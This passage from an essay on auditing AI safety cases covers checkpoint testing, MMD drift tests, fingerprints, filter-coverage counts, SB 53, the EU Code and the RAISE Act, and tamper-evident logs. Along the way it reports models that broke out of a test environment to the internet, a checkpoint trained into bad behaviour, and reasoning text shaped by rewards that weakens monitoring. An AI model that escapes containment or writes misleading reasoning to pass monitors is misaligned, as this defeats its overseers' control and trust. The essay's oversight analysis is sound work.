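METR's review of the August report's misalignment section came later still, on October 20. That was 97 days after the coverage date, and Anthropic had by then released another model, Claude Opus 5. At least one detailed response therefore came from people who had seen the private text. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work as relatively lightweight and based solely on that text, so they were judging Anthropic's argument and not checking it against the model in service.

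Even a report published promptly may rest on tests of an earlier version of the model than the one in service. Developers save copies of a model's weights during training, called checkpoints, and often start testing before the final copy exists. When Anthropic reviews a model before using it widely inside the company, the evidence comes mostly or entirely from older checkpoints, according to TheZvi. This is hard to avoid, because waiting for the final copy would delay the review.

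Checkpoints of the same model can behave very differently. Early in the training of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a faulty dataset taught the model to engage in bad behavior that it was only supposed to report. At that stage, it was about twice as likely as Mythos Preview had been at a similar point to continue a harmful answer that someone else had begun. Anthropic found the fault and restarted training from a point before it. Tests of the faulty checkpoint would have made the released models look less safe than they were, while a fault that enters after testing makes a model look safer than it is. A system card should therefore say which checkpoint produced each important result and which tests the developer repeated on the released model.

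### Testing a service from outside

Outsiders can check for some changes to a model by saving its answers to a fixed set of questions and asking the same questions later. A model's answers to the same question usually vary, so one different answer doesn't show that the model has changed. The tester needs to know whether the overall pattern of answers has changed.

A common measure is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. In its squared form it is:

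MMD² = S(old, old) + S(new, new) − 2 × S(old, new)

S(old, old) is the average similarity between two different answers in the old sample, S(new, new) is the same average for the new sample, and S(old, new) is the average similarity between an old answer and a new one. If the service has not changed, old answers should resemble new ones as much as they resemble each other, and MMD² will be close to zero.

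Suppose a customer asks the chat assistant the same borderline question about network security ten times in September and ten times in October. The assistant refuses seven times in September and three times in October. The similarity between two answers is 1 if both are refusals or both are helpful, and 0 otherwise.

- Within September, 24 of the 45 possible pairs match, so S(old, old) = 0.53.
- Within October, 24 of 45 pairs also match, so S(new, new) = 0.53.
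- Between the months, 42 of 100 pairs match, so S(old, new) = 0.42.
- MMD² = 0.53 + 0.53 − 0.84, or about 0.23 before rounding.

To check whether 0.23 is unusually high, the customer randomly splits the 20 answers into two groups of ten and recalculates MMD². About 18% of random splits give a value at least this high, so the change could easily be chance. If the customer had asked 40 times each month and received 28 refusals and then 12, MMD² would be about 0.30. Only 0.07% of random splits would give a value at least that high, so the customer could be fairly sure that something had changed.

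Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) developed a more sensitive version in *Model Equality Testing*. It compares the text of the answers to many questions. With an average of ten answers per question, its median detection rate was 77.4% across a range of alterations to a model. They then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models and found that 11 gave answers that differed statistically from those of the weights Meta had released. The released weights gave them a fixed standard for comparison, whereas customers of Claude or ChatGPT can compare new answers only with those they have saved.

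Some services also reveal the probability the model gives to each possible next word. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues used these probabilities to detect changes as small as a single step of further training, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. This method would work very well for monitoring a service, but many developers don't provide the probabilities.

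A customer who tests a service every week, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, will get two or three false alarms a year even if the service never changes. Repeating the test after each alarm helps identify the false ones, since a real change will usually still be there the next day.

Comparing answers is much less useful for checking safeguards. An outsider who sent the chat assistant 500 harmful requests to measure its filter would lose the account after five were blocked, so only the company, or someone with its permission, can run that test. Public users could not have found Anthropic's contractor gap either, because the filters were working on their own accounts. Outsiders also cannot sample a model that the developer uses only internally, such as Model 2, which Axios reports Anthropic staff use heavily.

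A dishonest developer could also try to evade the test. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, examined providers that secretly replace a model with a cheaper one. They found that tests based only on text have trouble detecting subtle substitutions and providers that adapt to the test. Even a correct alarm shows the customer only that the answers have changed. The cause could be a retrained model, a reworded instruction or faster software, and the company still has to explain which.

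### What a fingerprint can prove

A developer can identify its files more precisely with a cryptographic fingerprint, or hash. A program such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, changing a single weight gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files that give the same string. Nobody can reconstruct a model from its fingerprint, so the developer can publish the fingerprint and keep the model secret.

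Each version of a safety case should list a separate fingerprint for each part of the system in service. When the chat assistant's filter failed in October, readers could have compared these fingerprints, which are invented and shortened to four characters.

| Part | October 5 | October 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of model 2 | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| System instructions | 51d7 | 51d7 |
| Weights of filter 2 | a904 | a904 |
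| Filter settings | 3fb2 | d86a |

Readers would have known by October 12, a week before the company published version 5, that the filter's settings had changed, but not how they had changed or whether the change mattered. A company that adjusts its instructions every day would publish a new fingerprint every day, and most of the changes would be harmless.

Fingerprints of short files can leak information. If the settings file contains only a number from 1 to 10,000, an attacker can fingerprint all 10,000 possible files and see which one matches. The company can prevent this by adding a long random string to the file before fingerprinting it. It gives the string only to an inspector, who can then confirm that the private file is the one the company fingerprinted.

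A fingerprint also doesn't show that the file is running. The company could publish the right fingerprint and serve a different model, deliberately or because one group of servers missed an update. Some processors can reduce this problem by measuring the software they load and signing the measurement with a key built into the chip. A customer can then check what the machine that answered had loaded. But this covers only the machines and files that the company includes, and some safeguards depend on people. For instance, Anthropic's internal monitoring ends with researchers who read around 50 records of model activity a week, and a fingerprint can't show whether they did the reading.

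The safety claim may be false even if every fingerprint matches, because people can learn something new about weights that have not changed. Mythos Preview, like other recent models, writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Anthropic checks this text for signs of bad intentions. The text is less trustworthy if it affected the model's rewards in training, because the model may have learned to write what earns a good score. TheZvi quotes Anthropic's August estimate that the text affected rewards in 5.1% of the training episodes it examined for Mythos Preview, compared with 0.2% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic believes this substantially damaged its ability to monitor Mythos Preview's reasoning.

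That discovery would not change Mythos Preview's fingerprint, but it would weaken an argument that relied on reading the model's reasoning. Similarly, a new way past an unchanged filter would weaken an argument that relied on the filter, and the fingerprint would stay the same. A fingerprint therefore belongs with each test result, to show which system the developer tested. An indicator that triggers a revision still has to measure whether the safeguards are working.

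### Counting what the filter sees

None of these methods would have found the contractor gap, because each compares the system with its own earlier state, and the filters had been off for contractors from the beginning. A simple count might have revealed it. The company would list every route to the model, and for each route an inspector would compare the number of exchanges the servers handled with the number the filter checked.

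For the chat assistant, one week might look like this.

| Route | Exchanges served | Exchanges filtered |
|---|---|---|
| Public website | 4,000,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Bank's customer-service bot | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| Contractors | 60,000 | 0 |

The inspector can easily notice the zero without reading any conversations or understanding how the filter works. Anthropic's 133 million exchanges over eleven months averaged about 400,000 a day, which would have been hard to overlook. Anthropic could have counted them from the raw transcripts it kept, even though the flag had turned off the usual logs.

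The served total has to come from the servers or the billing system, not from the safety team's records. Otherwise one flag could remove an exchange from both columns, and the totals would still match. The inspector should also check that the traffic on the listed routes adds up to everything the servers handled, because a company that has forgotten a route will leave it off the list, just as Anthropic left its human feedback platforms out of the February report.

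## Who keeps the record and how tampering or gaps would show

An inspector's count of filtered exchanges will help outsiders next year only if it is still available and unchanged. So far, the company with the chat assistant has held the only copy of its record. It could make the record unreliable by altering a version, removing one, or never publishing one it owed its readers.

| Failure | Example | What exposes it | What repairs it |
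|---|---|---|---|
| Alteration | In version 3, the company changes 10 solved break-ins to 7 and leaves the old date | A fingerprint of the original that somebody else holds | A copy of the original |
| Removal | It deletes version 1, which rated the risk "very low" | A numbered list that somebody else holds | A copy of version 1 |
| Non-publication | It never reports the filter failure of October 9–13 | A rule on what it must publish, and when | Somebody who can make it publish |

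A remedy for one of these problems does little for the others. A fingerprint would expose the false 7, but nobody can rebuild a deleted page from its fingerprint. A library with a copy of every published version could replace version 1, but it would have no record of a failure that the company never wrote up. A strict duty to publish wouldn't by itself stop a company from editing the text a month later.

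### What the law requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect at the start of 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and review it at least once a year. If they make a "material modification" to the framework, they must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days.

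When the developer deploys a new model or a substantially modified version of an old one, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the role of outside evaluators. It can include these summaries in a system card. The developer may redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe and justify each redaction as far as secrecy allows, and keep the redacted text for five years.

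These rules have several gaps. The law does not define "material modification", as DLA Piper (2025) points out, so the developer makes the first judgment about which changes need a reason. The developer also decides when a model is "substantially modified", but must explain in its framework how it decides. The law does not require old versions to stay online, and it gives nobody an express right to read the redacted text during the five years. The Attorney General, who alone can sue for the law's civil penalties, could presumably demand it in court.

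The law's definition of "deploy" excludes giving a model to a third party mainly for development or evaluation. Anthropic's contractors tested and rated its models without the bioweapon filters, and giving them that access probably falls under this exception. Developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months, but the public has no right to see these summaries. An earlier draft of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030. Its backers dropped the audits to answer opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

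The EU's rules come much closer to requiring a full version history, though mainly for officials to see. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act, requires every framework update to have a version number, a date and a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed. The developer gives the Commission's AI Office unredacted access within five business days of confirming the update. The Commission has been able to enforce the underlying rules since August 2, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

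For each model, the developer also writes a Model Report, which is nearly a safety case. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a web copy of the relevant part of the Code, the developer must explain in detail why the model's risks are acceptable and name the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold.

If something "materially" undermines the explanation, such as a serious incident or access to new tools, the developer must update the report, again with a version number, date and changelog. If the developer deliberately changes the model, it must finish the update before releasing the change. For other causes, it must finish within "a reasonable amount of time". It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions for models that have not changed.

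The Model Report must include any available reports from outside evaluators, who keep control over publishing their own findings. The AI Office therefore receives reviews and versions together, somewhat like a reader of F1000Research. However, these reviews cover the tests of the model, not the text of the report. A developer can give the office access through a web link, so officials need to save their own copy each time.

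The public gets less information, since developers only have to publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce severe risks. They can leave out sensitive material, and the Code does not expressly require the summaries to include a changelog. Developers must also keep detailed records of a model's design, tests and safeguards for at least ten years after its release, but these are for the AI Office rather than the public. The law firm A&O Shearman notes that the Code's transparency chapter has a similar ten-year rule for previous versions of a model's documentation.

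Developers that want to follow the Code can start from METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). METR added a changelog section in the November 2025 version and published that version side by side with the August one so readers can compare them.

New York almost required developers to keep the kind of revision history an auditor would want. The New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, would have required a developer to keep an unredacted copy of its safety protocol, with "records and dates of any updates or revisions", for as long as the model was in service plus five years. The attorney general could have read the protocol on request. The developer would also have had to keep test records detailed enough for other people to repeat the tests.

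Governor Kathy Hochul signed that bill in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to amend it. She objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendment replaced the retention rules with ones close to California's. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Hochul signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, and that it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

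A promising addition to the amended text (New York State Senate, 2026) lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services add reporting or publication requirements. The text gives sending safety frameworks to the office as an example, so the office could probably require developers to file every version without a new law.

| | California | EU Code | New York, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
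| What the public sees | Framework, reasons for material changes, summaries of risk assessments | Summaries of frameworks and Model Reports, where necessary | As in California |
| What officials also see | Confidential summaries of risks from internal use | Unredacted frameworks and Model Reports, with changelogs | As in California, plus anything the new office requires |
| What the developer must keep | Redacted text, five years | Model documentation, at least ten years after release | Redacted text, five years |
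| Who is entitled to the full history | Nobody expressly | The AI Office, from developers that signed | Nobody expressly |

### A gap that a promise made visible

In May 2026, OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework* that California's AI safety law required. On September 14, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused the company of breaking that law at least three times that year.

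OpenAI had committed in the framework to assessing each new model and assigning it a tier from one to three in each of four categories: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It had since released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July, and GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI should have produced twelve ratings for these three releases but had published none.

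OpenAI said it was "confident" it had complied with the law. It called its older Preparedness Framework the "foundation" of how it manages severe risks, and said the new framework explains how its practices fit particular regulations. It had published assessments of both GPT-5.6 and Astra under the older framework and had given Astra the highest cyber risk rating, "critical", so the dispute over cyberattacks may be mostly about labels.

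Leaving out an assessment for loss of control is harder to justify. The Midas Project says that the Preparedness Framework has no such assessment, and OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the internet. California's definition of catastrophic risk also includes a model evading its developer's control. The definition does not include harmful manipulation, so the duty to publish summaries may not cover manipulation, although OpenAI must still follow its own framework.

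Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI assigned the tiers and kept them private, never assigned them, or believed its other tests were enough. By early December, there appeared to be no lawsuit or official finding on the allegation.

Someone who read only Astra's system card would have had no reason to look for a loss-of-control tier. The Midas Project could point to a gap because OpenAI had listed the four categories in advance and the law required it to follow its list. By contrast, nobody can interpret xAI's absence from METR's pilot, because xAI had no duty to take part.

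This gives developers a reason to promise less, because a developer with a vaguer framework would have had fewer visible gaps. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, told Fortune that "it's totally up to them to choose what the rules are". The EU Code reduces this problem by naming the same four categories for every developer that signs it.

A developer can also change what a promise means without revising its wording. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had classified as highly capable in cybersecurity. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* argues that this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also operate independently over long periods. OpenAI conceded that its framework's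 wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the intent in the model's safety report.

Anyone who later read only the framework would have missed the clarification. A developer that clarifies a commitment should publish the clarification as a new version of the commitment itself, with a date and a reason.

### How a log exposes an alteration

The official file of SB 53 ends with a timestamped statement that nobody has altered it since its release. A developer could protect each version of a safety case with a digital signature, which stops matching if anyone changes the file. This would expose changes made by outsiders, but the developer could still edit an earlier version and sign it again.

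A tamper-evident log deals with this. Browser makers rely on such logs to catch fraudulent website certificates. For safety cases, a log would work as follows.

1. **Fingerprint each version.** The keeper takes one 64-character SHA-256 fingerprint of the text, version number and date together.
2. **Combine the fingerprints.** The keeper joins them in pairs and fingerprints each pair, then does the same with the results until only one fingerprint, called the root, is left.
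3. **Publish the root.** The keeper sends it to several outsiders, who each save it.
4. **Check inclusion.** A reader who has a version can confirm that it is in the log.
5. **Check consistency.** As the log grows, anyone with an old root can confirm that the keeper has only added entries.

Suppose the log contains eight versions. The keeper has fingerprinted the pairs 1–2, 3–4, 5–6 and 7–8, then the groups 1–4 and 5–8, and finally all eight.

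To check version 3, a reader fingerprints their own copy and asks the keeper for the fingerprints of version 4, pair 1–2 and group 5–8. The reader combines the fingerprints of versions 3 and 4, then combines the result with the fingerprint of pair 1–2, and then with that of group 5–8. If the final result matches the published root, the log contains exactly this text. If the company has changed 10 break-ins to 7 in the reader's copy, the result will not match, and nobody knows a practical way to find other fingerprints that would make it match.

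Each extra level doubles the number of versions the log can hold, so ten levels are enough for 1,024. To check any one version in a log of 1,000, a reader therefore needs at most ten fingerprints, or 640 characters, from the keeper.

The consistency check is just as short. Suppose a customer saved the root when the log had only four versions. This root is the fingerprint of group 1–4. The keeper supplies the fingerprint of group 5–8, and the customer combines it with the saved root. If the result matches the new root, the first four entries are still there, unaltered and in the same order. If the company deletes version 1 from its website, the log still proves that version 1 existed, but not what was in it.

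A simpler design, which would be good enough for documents alone, is a chain in which each new fingerprint covers the latest document and the previous fingerprint. Checking an early version in a chain of 1,000 can take almost 1,000 fingerprints, but these would fit in a text file of about 64 kilobytes, and frontier developers might need 20 years to publish that many major safety documents.

The pairing method becomes useful if the log also covers the systems in service. If six developers each fingerprinted their weights, instructions, filters and filter settings once a day, together they would add 8,760 entries a year. After ten years, a reader would need at most 17 fingerprints to check any entry.

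A dishonest keeper could run two logs and show one to the regulator and the other to customers. Each log would pass every test when checked alone. The outsiders who receive the roots therefore need to compare them, and should sign a new root only after checking that it is consistent with the last one.

### Fixing a text that readers can't see

In version 4, the company redacted two passages that describe ways to disguise harmful requests, and both are still redacted in version 5. If the log covered only the public text, the company could rewrite those passages later and claim they had always read that way.

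It can rule this out by fingerprinting each passage separately, adding a different long random string to each to prevent anyone from guessing the text from its fingerprint. It then combines these fingerprints into one for the whole document and records that one in the log. In the public version, each redacted passage appears only as its fingerprint. The fingerprints below are invented and shortened to four characters, and version 6 is a later revision.

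| Passage | Version 5 | Version 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 12: what the filter blocks | Public text | Public text |
| 31: how the disguise works | Redacted: 8e15 | Redacted: 8e15 |
| 44: other disguises that testers tried | Redacted: c2b9 | Redacted: 07fa |

The company reuses the random string for a passage that has not changed, so readers can see that passage 31 is the same in both versions without seeing its text. The new fingerprint for passage 44 suggests that the company rewrote it, and a reader can ask why. The company could make an unchanged passage look rewritten by changing its random string, but it could not hide a real change.

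An inspector with the private text and the random strings can check every passage. Once the disguise no longer works on any product, the company can release passage 31 by itself, and anyone can confirm that it is the original. But if the company deletes the passage after the five years that California requires, and nobody else has a copy, its fingerprint will be useless.

These checks don't make a safety case true. If Anthropic had logged its February 2026 risk report, every check would have succeeded even though the bioweapon filters were off for its contractors. A company could also log a page of nonsense as a redacted passage, and only an inspector would find out.

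The log can't prove that the record is complete either. If the company had never entered its October filter failure, the remaining entries would still have been consistent with one another, and their numbers would have shown no gap.

It would help if the company promised an entry on the first Monday of every month, even when it had nothing to report. In November, it would have had to disclose the failure, miss a publicly known date, or falsely claim that all its safeguards had worked. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, so a developer subject to the law would take a legal risk by making such a claim about a serious safeguard.

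However, the deterrent is weak because the penalty is at most $1 million per violation, under 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to owe it. The law also excuses reasonable statements made in good faith, so a developer that didn't know about a gap would probably avoid the penalty. That seems fair, but it means a schedule works best against developers that deliberately stay silent.

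### Watchdogs and web archives

Outsiders already keep parts of this record without anyone's permission. The Midas Project's Watchtower dashboard tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and violations of them. ConductAtlas (2026) saves copies of company web pages and gives each a timestamp and a fingerprint.

ConductAtlas has copies of OpenAI's web page about its *Frontier Governance Framework* from September 2, 2026, with a fingerprint beginning 77e2, and from September 4, with a fingerprint beginning 5cf8. The different fingerprints show that something on the page changed between those dates. But the page links to the framework as a separate file. If OpenAI replaced that file and kept the same address, the page's fingerprint would stay the same. Adding a link to an unrelated article could change the fingerprint without changing any commitment.

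An archive therefore needs to save the documents themselves, not only the pages that announce them. It should also send the documents' fingerprints to someone else, since an archive that holds both the copy and the fingerprint could replace both.

Large public archives such as the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine save only the pages their software finds, so they can miss a version that was online for only a few days. Site owners can also ask them to exclude pages. Anyone who relies on a safety case should therefore save a copy on the day they read it.

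### Choosing a keeper

No single keeper does well on everything an auditor would want.

| Keeper | Independence | Access to private text | Main cost | Permanence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | None | Complete | Very little | Lasts as long as the company wants it to |
| Reviewer | Fair, if the developer has no veto | Often good, under a confidentiality agreement | Time taken from reviewing | Depends on funding |
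| Regulator | Good, unless the industry captures it | Potentially complete | Expert staff | Good, but laws can change |
| Journal-like platform | Good, if many developers pay | None, unless developers deposit it | Staff to handle versions and reviews | Good, if libraries hold copies |
| Web archive | Very good | None | Storage and volunteers' time | Good, but with gaps |

The developer has to supply the documents in any case, and it can keep a decent record voluntarily, as Anthropic does with the nine versions of its safety framework. But it also has a reason to change the documents. A reviewer may have excellent access but be unable to share what it knows. METR received the revised sabotage report in March 2026 while working under a nondisclosure agreement, and the public still lacks the text. A reviewer also has an interest in how its past judgments look, so it shouldn't hold the only copy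 of them.

Regulators are the obvious choice to keep unredacted versions because they can compel developers to hand them over, but they need enough staff to read them. In the statement published with the EU Code, the experts who led the drafting urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff. They expected only about 5 to 15 developers to be subject to these rules.

Officials and developers also hire from the same small group of experts. One contributor to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a study of how to carry out California's law, now works at Anthropic, another at OpenAI, and a third at the state office that receives developers' confidential summaries. Though not improper, this overlap is a good reason to choose a log that people can check without trusting whoever runs it.

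Dividing the work is probably the best arrangement. The independent office that handles reviews could also hold the public versions and run the log. A regulator would keep the unredacted texts with their random strings, and web archives and university libraries would keep public copies and save the roots. A developer could then change the record unnoticed only if several organizations cooperated, including some it doesn't pay.

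The record would be cheap to keep. Even at 20 megabytes each, 1,000 versions would take up 20 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. Most of the money would go to staff who keep a calendar of what each developer has promised and ask about anything that doesn't arrive. The Midas Project does similar work now, but it can't order anyone to answer.

In New York, the amended RAISE Act already provides a source of funding by requiring large developers to share the costs of the state's new office. They cannot operate a frontier model in the state without paying. The office must also publish a list of the large developers that have filed the required disclosure statements. If it used its rulemaking power to collect every version of their safety frameworks and risk reports, it could publish each version's fingerprint beside the developer's name, along with the date it expects the next version.
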